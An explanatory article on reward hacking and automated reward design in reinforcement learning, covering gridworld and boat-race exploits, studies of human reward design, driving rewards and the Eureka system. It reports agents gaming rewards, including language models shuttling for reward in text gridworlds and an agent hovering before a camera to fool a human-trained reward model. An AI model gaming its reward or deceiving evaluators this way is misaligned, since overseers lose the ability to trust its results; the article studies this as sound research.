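# Automated reward design and reward hacking in reinforcement learning

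## Reward functions, proxies and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called reward. Engineers use it to train robots, driving systems, game players and language models. A reward function, which is a formula or short program, calculates the reward from what has just happened. It seldom captures everything its writers want, so agents often find unintended ways to collect reward, which is usually called reward hacking. Since 2023, language models and search programs have taken over some of the work of writing reward functions, and on benchmarks their functions often match or beat those written by people. These results don't establish whether the generated functions also lead to less reward hacking.

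### The basic terms, on a small track

Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the agent a number for that step. The rule by which the agent picks its actions, usually a neural network, is its policy, written $\pi$. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected discounted return

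$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \geq 1} \gamma^{\,t-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, typically 0.99 or so, makes a reward now worth slightly more than the same reward later.

For a set of tiny test worlds, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a boat race that fits on a five-by-five grid. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall, and every second cell carries an arrow pointing clockwise. Each step costs 1, and entering an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow earns 3. The designers want the boat to do laps. Compare a policy that does them with one that steps onto the first arrow, steps back, and repeats:

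| Step | Lapping | Reward | Shuttling | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | onto the first arrow | +2 | onto the first arrow | +2 |
| 2 | onto the next plain cell | −1 | back to the start | −1 |
| 3 | onto the second arrow | +2 | onto the first arrow | +2 |
| 4 | onto the next plain cell | −1 | back to the start | −1 |
| Total after 8 steps | one full lap | +4 | no progress | +4 |

Laps and the shuttle earn the same reward at every step, so their returns are equal for any discount factor, and no training algorithm could learn from this reward that laps are better. In practice, agents tend to learn the shuttle. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which uses the same track, reports that an agent trained on this reward alone discovers the shuttle, while its real progress (clockwise moves minus counter-clockwise ones) stays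 at zero.

### Reward, fitness function and intended objective

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a larger version of the grid example. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course and get nothing for progress itself. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course.

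OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, so it included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for comparing learning systems on racing games. The score was used both as the reward during training and as the measure of the finished agent's performance, so the boat in the lagoon rated as an excellent racer without finishing the race.

The reward function $R$ is what the agent trains on. Designers use the fitness function $F$ to judge the trained policy, and reward design methods use it to rank candidate rewards. The intended objective is what the designers want done, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy is any measurable stand-in for that objective. Outside toy problems, $R$ and $F$ are usually both proxies.

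For each gridworld, Leike and colleagues wrote a second function that scores the behaviour they want and is hidden from the agent, so the gap between reward and intention can be measured. In the boat race, this function measures net clockwise motion. They concede that in real applications even the designer has no such function, and that it exists only implicitly in the behaviour the designer hopes for.

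### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is earning high reward through behaviour that fails the intended objective. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the second term in *Specification gaming*, an article on some 60 examples they had collected at DeepMind. In one, a simulated robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. Picking the brick up and placing it is fairly hard, so the agent flipped it over instead, which also raised the bottom face.

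In the original brick-stacking experiment, described in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) first tried a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else. The arm learned nothing, because with nine joints to control and 7.5 seconds per attempt, random movements almost never produced a stack. They then used reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards on the way to a rare one. The arm received 0.125 for getting its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it. With some further terms for distance, it learned the whole task. But the intermediate rewards also caused failures along the way. The agent flipped the brick because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on it. In another case, the agent grasped the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped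 before the stacking reward started. Such failures are a general risk of reward shaping because added rewards can change which policy is best, except in a special form called potential-based shaping.

Whether a behaviour counts as a hack depends on what people wanted from the agent. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for someone testing learning algorithms on Atari games, an agent that exploits a loophole has done well. They also compare the flipped brick with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Both are unexpected ways to score highly on the stated objective, and Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to separate the good surprises from the bad. A study that doesn't specify what was wanted therefore can't really report a rate of reward hacking.

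Reward tampering is a different problem, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent might rewrite the reward function's code, skew the feedback that trains the function, or corrupt the function's inputs. The Lego arm did none of this, since the program was intact and its inputs were accurate. A tomato-watering gridworld is a less clear case. The agent is rewarded for the number of tomato plants that look watered, and it can make them all look watered by stepping into a cell that puts a bucket over its head. Leike and colleagues classify this as reward gaming. Under the definitions of Everitt and colleagues it is tampering with the inputs, and they note that the term "reward hacking" has often covered unintended reward from any cause. The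 narrower usage seems better for judging reward design, because a better formula can close a loophole in the formula, but even a perfect one is useless if the agent controls its inputs.

Failure to learn can be mistaken for reward hacking, even though an agent that has learned nothing should collect little reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text and had language models play them for up to 50 steps without being told the aim. In one boat race, GPT-5-mini recognisably hacked the reward by shuttling between two cells after step 36, and it continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Çağatan and Zhao also call the behaviour of Qwen3-235B-Instruct a clear exploit, but that model averaged −19.94 in visible reward. Shuttling steadily for 50 steps would have earned about +25, so the model was mostly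 failing to collect reward.

A gap between visible and hidden reward isn't conclusive evidence of hacking either. In another of these worlds, the short route to the goal crosses a penalty tile. The visible reward function deducts 30 points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, which is in half the episodes, while the hidden function always deducts 30. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in visible reward and 13.39 in hidden reward. That gap of about 15 is what one would expect from a model that crosses the tile every time, whether or not the supervisor is there. Çağatan and Zhao's training results are better evidence of hacking, because the gap widened when they trained smaller open models directly on the visible reward.

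An agent can also learn a wrong goal under a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that gave a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. The reward function was correct because it rewarded reaching the coin, which was what the designers wanted. But the agents had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin during training.

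Goal misgeneralization differs from reward hacking in that the agent scores badly on the reward function it was trained on once conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. When the experimenters instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. Shah and colleagues count only the first case as goal misgeneralization, because in the second the agent had also lost its skills. In CoinRun, the reward was already correct, so the remedy was to change the training levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of them greatly reduced the problem.

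### The reward design problem

Training directly on a fitness function can fail, as the Lego arm shows. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) turned this observation into a general framework. The framework is modelled on evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success while the animals respond to hunger, thirst and curiosity.

In one experiment by Singh, Lewis and Barto, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and let agents learn under each for 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only. Every reward function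 that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and fitness peaked when that penalty was 0.04. Some of the others made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent hardly ate. This is reward hacking, with eating as the intended objective. The search rejected those reward functions because the fitness function measured exactly what the experimenters cared about.

A later paper, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defines the optimal reward function as the one that maximises expected fitness over a whole distribution of environments. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, restate the problem for a single environment as a tuple,

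$$P = \langle M, \mathcal{R}, A, F \rangle .$$

Here $M$ is the world model, meaning the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states. $\mathcal{R}$ is the space of reward functions under consideration. $A$ is the learning procedure, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns the policy $A(R)$ that results from training on it in $M$. $F$ gives any policy a single number. The task is to find

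$$\hat{R} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(A(R)).$$

This is one search inside another. The inner search is for a policy with a high return under $R$, and the outer search is for an $R$ whose policy has high fitness. A solution is good only relative to the learner, because the same reward function may work under one training algorithm and fail under another. The discount factor is also part of the learner. Singh and colleagues stress that it is not used to calculate fitness, which in their experiments is the total amount of food eaten.

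The tuple has no entry for the intended objective. Ma and colleagues describe $F$ as the ground-truth reward function, which is harmless in the food-and-water world because the experimenters' goal and their fitness function were the same. But if $F$ were the CoastRunners score, a successful outer search would produce reward functions that send boats to the lagoon.

Automated reward design covers any method that produces or revises $R$ in place of a person writing it by hand. The oldest approach is search. Singh, Lewis and Barto searched all 3,240 of their candidates, while *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* used an evolutionary algorithm to look for reward functions that make a task easier to learn than its natural reward does. More recently, language models have written reward functions as programs. In Eureka, GPT-4 drafts reward code and revises it after seeing how training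 went. A third approach is to train a network, called a reward model, to supply the reward, using people's preferences, demonstrations or images. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that exploited such a model. The agent hovered between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object, which fooled the person whose judgements trained the model.

A test of whether automation reduces reward hacking would hold $M$ and $A$ fixed, including the number of training steps, and change only the source of $R$. It would also need a measure of the intended objective that was not used to design the reward, because a fitness function that guided the search is not an independent check on the result. In a gridworld, the hidden performance function can be this measure if the search had no access to it; with a robot, a person may need to watch the behavior. The test would then compare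 automated and hand-written rewards by the share of trained policies that earn a high return under their own reward function, relative to the best known for that function, but fail on the independent measure.

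## How often rewards written by people go wrong

Whether automated reward design is an improvement depends on how well people design rewards themselves. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had each designed a reward function within the past year. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, training an agent, looking at the result, changing the reward and training again. Seven had caught the agent exploiting a loophole and had changed the function to close it. Only four reported no suboptimal behaviour after training. The survey could count only the faults that practitioners noticed. The researchers also had people design rewards for a task small enough to check exactly, which gives a better idea of the faults people miss.

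### Thirty designers and one gridworld

The task was a variant of the food-and-water world from *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, in which a thirsty agent can't eat and fitness is the number of steps without hunger. In this version, an episode lasts 200 steps, walls block some moves, eating keeps hunger away for one step, and thirst has a 10 percent chance of returning on each step. Participants knew that fitness was the goal.

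Booth and colleagues write each reward function as four numbers, for the states [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. Although the unshaped reward [0, 0, 1, 1] reproduces the fitness function and every available algorithm could learn from it, 97 percent of the participants added shaping.

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth, but 17 were PhD students and 7 were undergraduates, so "expert" overstates the experience of some of them. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four one.

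Booth and colleagues tested each final reward by computing its optimal policy with value iteration, a planning method that finds the best behaviour from the known rules of the world. A reward passed in a given layout if an agent following its optimal policy ate as often as one following the optimal policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. Slow learning can't cause a failure here, so any failure comes from the reward or from the discount factor, which participants also chose. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With them as far apart as possible, only 14 passed, so the other 16 (53 percent) failed to specify the task.

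One participant's reasoning shows how this happens. The participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being both, the worst. Having drunk seemed better than having eaten, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. These are reasonable ratings of the four states, but the agent accumulates reward over time. It receives 0.3 on most steps if it stays at the water, while if it goes to the food, it risks getting thirsty and having to walk back at −1 per step. The optimal policy is therefore to drink forever. An agent that finds this policy earns the highest possible return and never eats, which is reward hacking in the strict sense.

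Most participants (83 percent) rated states in this way at some point, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

The 53 percent is not an estimate for robots or vehicles. The one-hour limit and strict pass mark may have raised the figure, since a reward would fail if its optimal policy ate slightly too little. But real tasks involve far more than four numbers, and their designers have no exact planner to find the mistake. The figure also counts every reward whose optimal policy fails, although a weak learner might never find that policy.

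### When a reward suits only one learner

A reward can also look good because it happens to suit the algorithm that the designer tried it with. Let $F_D(R)$ be the average fitness of policies trained on reward $R$ by a collection $D$ of learners, where a learner means an algorithm together with its settings. Booth and colleagues call a reward $R_1$ overfitted to a smaller collection $D_1$ if some other reward $R_2$ exists for which

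$$F_{D_1}(R_1) > F_{D_1}(R_2) \quad \text{but} \quad F_{D}(R_1) < F_{D}(R_2).$$

They looked for this in 5,196 reward functions for the food-and-water world, using Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns. Two of the rewards, $A = [-0.05, -0.1, 1, 0.5]$ and $B = [-1, -1, 0, 1]$, make a clear case. The researchers trained 1,000 agents on each at two discount factors. The midpoints of their published intervals give these averages over the whole of training:

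| Steps without hunger, out of 200 | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward A | 50 | 5 |
| Reward B | 30 | 49 |

A designer working at 0.99 would keep A, and one working at 0.5 would keep B. Some arithmetic explains why A fails at 0.5. Under A, being only hungry costs 0.1 per step, while being hungry and thirsty costs 0.05. A drink therefore makes every step slightly worse until the agent reaches the food. Suppose the food is five steps from the water. An agent that never drinks has a return of

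$$-0.05\,(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = -0.10.$$

If it drinks and sets off, it pays 0.1 on each of five steps and then earns 0.5 per step for eating. That income is worth about 1 on arrival, but five halvings reduce it to 1/32 at the outset:

$$-0.1\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{16}\right) + \tfrac1{32} \approx -0.16.$$

Staying thirsty is the better choice, so the agent goes hungry. The chance of getting thirsty again on the way makes the trip slightly worse still. With a discount factor of 0.99, food five steps away keeps 95 percent of its value, so the walk is clearly worthwhile. Reward B avoids this problem because it penalizes both hungry states equally. It probably scores lower at 0.99 because learning is slower, as penalties of 1 per step add up to values approaching −100, which Q-learning reaches only gradually.

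Such reversals were common. Booth and colleagues ranked all 5,196 rewards in each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates, so a reward's rank in one setting was almost no help in predicting its rank in another. Averaging only ten agents per reward added noise that also lowered these correlations, but the largest reversals persisted in 1,000 further runs.

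Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers trained agents on 107 rewards that participants had tried, using Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (PPO, DDQN and A2C). The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Under the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents averaged about 28 steps without hunger per episode in repeat runs, while A2C agents averaged about 3.

The participants' own choices were overfitted too. Twenty-two of them had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of those 22 (68 percent) had discarded a reward that beat their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. One had tried a reward that gave DDQN agents about 28 steps without hunger per episode, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave them 0.2. The 68 percent includes some mild cases, because the threshold for "beat" was only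 four steps per episode and any earlier reward could cross it under any of the three algorithms.

Much of this is failure to learn rather than reward hacking. Scores accumulate during training, so a reward that teaches the task slowly counts as bad even if the agent eventually masters it. Reward A at 0.5 is different, because even a perfect learner would go hungry under it. Trial and error doesn't separate these cases, because it selects rewards by score, and the score depends on both whether the reward describes the task and how quickly one particular learner picks it up. Only the first is sure to carry over to a different learner.

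### Driving rewards and eight checks

A gridworld built for an experiment may exaggerate the problem. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) instead examined rewards that researchers had used and published. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, 13 from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and reconstructed the complete reward function for ten, mostly by writing to the researchers. They then applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first five is flawed, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

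| Check | What counts as failing | Result for the driving rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| 2. Preference orderings | A trip that people agree is worse earns more | 7 of 9 failed |
| 3. Indifference points | The reward tolerates more risk than people would | 9 of 9 failed |
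| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show a bad habit that the reward pays for | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters is absent | 10 of 10 failed |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers tuned the reward to improve trained agents | All 8 that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the ending conditions or the length of a time step | 9 of 10 failed |

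The second check compares a parked car with a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway. The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, adds 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for complete collision damage. Knox and colleagues calculated that crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip scores 501, while staying parked scores 0. Seven of the nine rewards they could test this way score the crash higher than staying parked, although one of the seven was for a racing video game.

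An agent trained on the CARLA reward still has a reason not to crash, since finishing the trip earns 1,003. The fault matters when the choice is between taking a risk and waiting. The third check therefore asks how often a car could crash before its expected return fell below that of staying parked. One of the two rewards that passed the second check is for crossing an intersection, and it has three terms:

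- −0.01 for every time step of 0.2 seconds
- −10 for a collision
- +1 for reaching the other side

Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and covers 0.02 km. Its return is then $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and gives $-10 - 0.1 = -10.1$. A parked car sits through the full limit of 20 seconds, or 100 steps, for a return of −1. If a fraction $p$ of crossings succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

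$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835.$$

At this point the car crashes on about one crossing in six. For every crash it completes $0.835/0.165 \approx 5.06$ crossings and half of another, so it travels $(5.06 + 0.5) \times 0.02 \approx 0.11$ km per crash. Any policy safer than that earns more than staying parked. This calculation omits discounting, but applying the original work's discount factor of 0.99 only raises the distance to about 0.14 km.

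For comparison, the strictest of the nine rewards breaks even at 1.02 km per crash. Knox and colleagues put this at 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, which implies that the teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km. The intersection reward breaks even at roughly 18,000 times the teenager's crash rate. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since intersections are more dangerous than the average road and the human figures include only police-reported collisions, but neither difference comes close to explaining a factor of 18,000.

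The same equation gives the penalty the designers would have needed. With a collision penalty of $C$, the break-even point is $(C - 0.9)/1.8$ successful crossings per crash. For the break-even point to be 2,000 km per crash, or 100,000 crossings, $C$ would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

An untrained agent crashes constantly, so a large crash penalty can teach it to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. In their view, a fixed low penalty makes the task description depend on how badly the agent currently drives.

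Knox and colleagues did not retrain any agents, so their results show which behaviour the rewards favour, not how often cars hacked them. Their fourth check, which does concern trained behaviour, turned up little. The subtle case was a racing car that kept to the centre of the track, because its reward favoured that, when a better line was available. They suspect that trial and error had already removed the blatant loopholes, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles changes the reward. If so, tuning removed the failures that designers could see but left a tolerance for crashes that can only be found by calculation.

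### Comparing a reward with human rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a more general version of these comparisons, which also needs no training. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, the reward function ranks the same examples by return, and a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the rankings agree. It is a form of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

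$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Suppose a driving reward gives a safe trip 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely 90 percent of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so it ranks above the parked car. Most people would rank it below. The safe trip, the parked car, the crash and this policy form six pairs. The two rankings agree on five, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. The third driving check is for finding this kind of disagreement. But the coefficient does not measure how much each pair matters, so a reward whose only error was to swap two equally harmless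 behaviours would also score 0.67.

Eleven practitioners tried the coefficient in the food-and-water world, choosing repeatedly between two ready-made rewards. Without it, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. With it, they picked the better reward 93 percent of the time. But the ranking presented as an expert's came from the fitness function, so the result is little evidence of how well the coefficient works with real human judgements, which are inconsistent.

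In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then used human judgements in a harder task. Another 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. Everyone could see the return that their weights gave to each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the pad in 63 percent of attempts on average, compared with 20 percent for the other five.

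With groups this small, the difference was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.042$). The standard error for the five unaided people was 20 percentage points, about as large as it can be for five success rates averaging 20 percent. This implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. This is a worse result for unaided human design than the gridworld one, though it rests on five people. The success rates also don't measure how often reward hacking occurred, because they don't show whether the failed landers were collecting high reward or had simply not learned.

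Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained a reward model to raise the score directly. Counting pairs provides no useful gradient for training, so they replaced the count with a smooth function of the difference in return between the two clips. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards matched or outperformed those from the standard method of learning from preferences.

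A high coefficient shows only that a reward agrees with somebody's ranking of the behaviours they were shown. If the clips from a boat race show only fast and slow laps, a reward based on the game's score could rank them all correctly and still lead a boat to circle in a lagoon. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting clips from agents partly trained on a variety of rewards, which makes the clips more likely to include odd behaviour.

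### What automation inherits

Automated design methods such as Eureka mostly speed up the same cycle of trial and error, and the extra speed could well fix the most common mistake in the gridworld study. The participants could see a graph of fitness, but they tried only about four different rewards each, and the food and water moved whenever they trained a new agent, so many probably never saw their final reward fail in a hard layout. In a world this small, a program would need little extra computation to test every candidate reward in all 12 layouts and with several learners.

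A program that can test many candidate rewards quickly may overfit more if it tests them all on a single learner, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a reward that scores well for reasons specific to that learner. Booth and colleagues raise a related concern about automated methods that fix the reward before tuning everything else, and they suggest tuning the two together.

Overfitting also complicates benchmark comparisons between automated and human rewards. A search that tunes its reward on the learner used for the final comparison has an advantage over a reward that a person wrote years earlier for a different algorithm. Its reward can score higher even if it describes the task no better. A fairer test would train several algorithms on both rewards, including some that were not used to design either reward.

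For driving, the first six checks apply to any reward, whether a person or a program wrote it, and the second and third need only a few lines of arithmetic. If a program wrote a reward with the same three weights that the intersection designers used, that reward would also allow a crash on one crossing in six, no matter how many candidates the program had tried first.

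## The view that automated search yields better rewards

In the gridworld and driving studies, people mostly put the right things into their rewards. The participants knew that hunger and thirst mattered, and the designers of the intersection reward knew that collisions did, but they made mistakes when turning that knowledge into numbers. The case for automated search is that a computer can do that conversion better. It can train an agent on each of several hundred candidate rewards, measure each agent's performance on the task and build on the best candidate. If a flaw lets agents collect reward without doing the task, those agents score badly on the task and the search drops the reward.

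Ma and colleagues have the most direct evidence for this. They gave Eureka, their program for writing rewards with GPT-4, some reward functions that experts had written for simulated robot hands, and had it improve them. In one task, called Kettle, the right hand has to pick up a kettle, the left hand a bucket, and the two have to pour water from one into the other. The expert's reward was

$$R = 1 - d_{\text{right}} - d_{\text{left}} + u .$$

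Here $d_{\text{right}}$ is the sum of the distances from the right hand's five fingertips to the kettle's handle, and $d_{\text{left}}$ is the same sum for the left hand and the bucket's handle. The last term, $u$, is zero until both sums fall below 0.7, and then equals $0.5 - 2d_{\text{spout}}$, where $d_{\text{spout}}$ is the distance from the spout to the bucket's handle.

These variables are sensible, but the formula can penalize progress. If the spout is more than 0.25 away from the bucket's handle, $u$ is negative, so the agent loses reward when its second hand comes within the threshold distance. In the training record, $d_{\text{left}}$ mostly stayed between 0.8 and 0.9, just outside that threshold, and the success rate stayed near zero. The penalty may well be the reason. Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 0.11 for the expert's reward and 0.91 for the best reward after one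 round of revision by GPT-4.

When Ma and colleagues had Eureka revise an expert's reward, the revised version beat both the expert's original and the reward Eureka produced from scratch on every task where they tried this. They suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at building rewards out of them.

Researchers automated the search for rewards long before language models could write them. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* evolved reward functions as whole programs. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) kept the terms of the standard rewards for four simulated robot tasks and searched only over their weights, training up to 1,000 agents per task. On the hardest task, making a humanoid travel as far as possible, this beat tuning the learning algorithm's own settings by 489 percent with one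 of the two algorithms tested. Language models can also add terms that nobody had thought of, which a search over weights can't do.

### How Eureka works

Eureka automates the whole design loop, the cycle of proposing a reward, training a policy on it, measuring the result and revising the reward. For each task it goes through these steps:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that lists what the agent can observe, such as the positions of the fingertips. GPT-4 receives this code, a short description of the task and some general advice on writing rewards. It gets no example reward for the task and no template.
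2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another.
3. Eureka trains one agent on each program that runs and scores the agent with the fitness function $F$.
4. GPT-4 receives the best of the 16 rewards, together with a written record of how training went, and writes 16 revisions of it.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until GPT-4 has produced five batches, or 80 candidates. Eureka does five such runs, each from scratch, so a task can use up to 400 candidates. It then selects the reward with the highest fitness. Large batches also make it likely that at least one program runs without crashing. Even if half of all programs crashed, the chance of all 16 in a batch crashing would be 1 in 65,536.

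This method requires a very fast simulator. Each of the five restarts took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, but the method would be impractical if an agent needed a week to learn the task.

The written record matters because $F$ is a single number and doesn't show why a reward failed. Every reward program therefore has to return its components separately. Eureka records the value of each component, and of $F$, at regular intervals during training and puts the lists into the prompt, along with advice on reading them. If success is always near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. It should rescale, rewrite or discard a component that hardly changes during training, and shrink one that is much larger than the others. GPT-4 sees only the latest best reward and its record, not earlier attempts.

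### One reward before and after an edit

In another of Eureka's tasks, a simulated five-fingered hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. $F$ is the number of targets the hand reaches in a row. The simulator stores an orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers. Let $d$ be the dot product of the object's quaternion and the target's. When the two orientations are half a turn apart, $d$ is 0. When they match, $d$ is 1 or −1, because every orientation has two quaternions with opposite signs.

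GPT-4's reward after the first round had only one component:

$$R_1 = e^{-10(1-d)} .$$

Agents trained on it reached a fitness of 9.29. The record showed that the component had levelled off at about 0.3 early in training. GPT-4 judged it mostly adequate and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. With $w$ for the speed of rotation, the second reward was

$$R_2 = e^{-10(1-d)} - \begin{cases} e^{-10(w-5)} & \text{if } w > 5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

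Fitness rose to 10.43, and Ma and colleagues present this as an example of targeted editing. GPT-4 wrote that the penalty would penalise large angular velocities, but the exponent has the wrong sign for that. The penalty is 0.90 per step at a speed of 5.01, 0.007 at 5.5, and practically zero at 10. The first component is also flawed. When the object matches the target perfectly with $d = -1$, the reward is $e^{-20}$, which is close to the lowest value the formula can give.

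The higher fitness might come from the odd barrier that the penalty creates around a speed of 5, or it might be luck, since each candidate gets only one training run and Eureka keeps the best of 16. Someone reviewing the code would probably have rejected both rewards. A defender of search can reply that the method is meant to find rewards like these, because it selects rewards by what agents learn from them, even if nobody understands why they work. That reply is fair as long as $F$ measures what people want.

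### Eureka's benchmark results

In 2023 Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from the Isaac Gym simulator and 20 from a benchmark for pairs of robot hands. The paper reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert ones on 83 percent of the tasks. This seems to include ties, because 83 percent is 24 of the 29 tasks, and Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 others.

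The second headline figure is an average normalised improvement of 52 percent. It uses the human-normalised score,

$$\frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{\lvert \text{Human} - \text{Sparse} \rvert},$$

where each entry is the fitness of agents trained on one kind of reward. "Sparse" stands for agents trained directly on $F$. Suppose these agents reach a fitness of 2, agents trained on the expert's reward reach 6 and agents trained on Eureka's reach 8. Eureka's score is then $(8-2)/4 = 1.5$, an improvement of 50 percent, although its agents are only a third better at the task than the expert's.

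If the expert's reward barely improves on the sparse one, the tiny denominator inflates the score. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 when calculating the 52 percent figure. Even so, a single task at the upper limit adds about 7 percentage points to the average.

Both the search and the written feedback seem to matter. Eureka's first rewards were worse on average than the experts' and surpassed them only after revision. Two rounds of 16 candidates also did better than one round of 32, so the gain doesn't come only from drawing more samples. When Ma and colleagues removed the record of each component from the feedback and gave GPT-4 only the values of $F$, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 percent, with larger losses on the more complex robots.

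The comparison used the same learning algorithm for all the final rewards, with settings that the benchmarks' designers had tuned to suit the expert rewards. But Eureka had also used that algorithm to select its rewards, so some of its lead may be overfitting.

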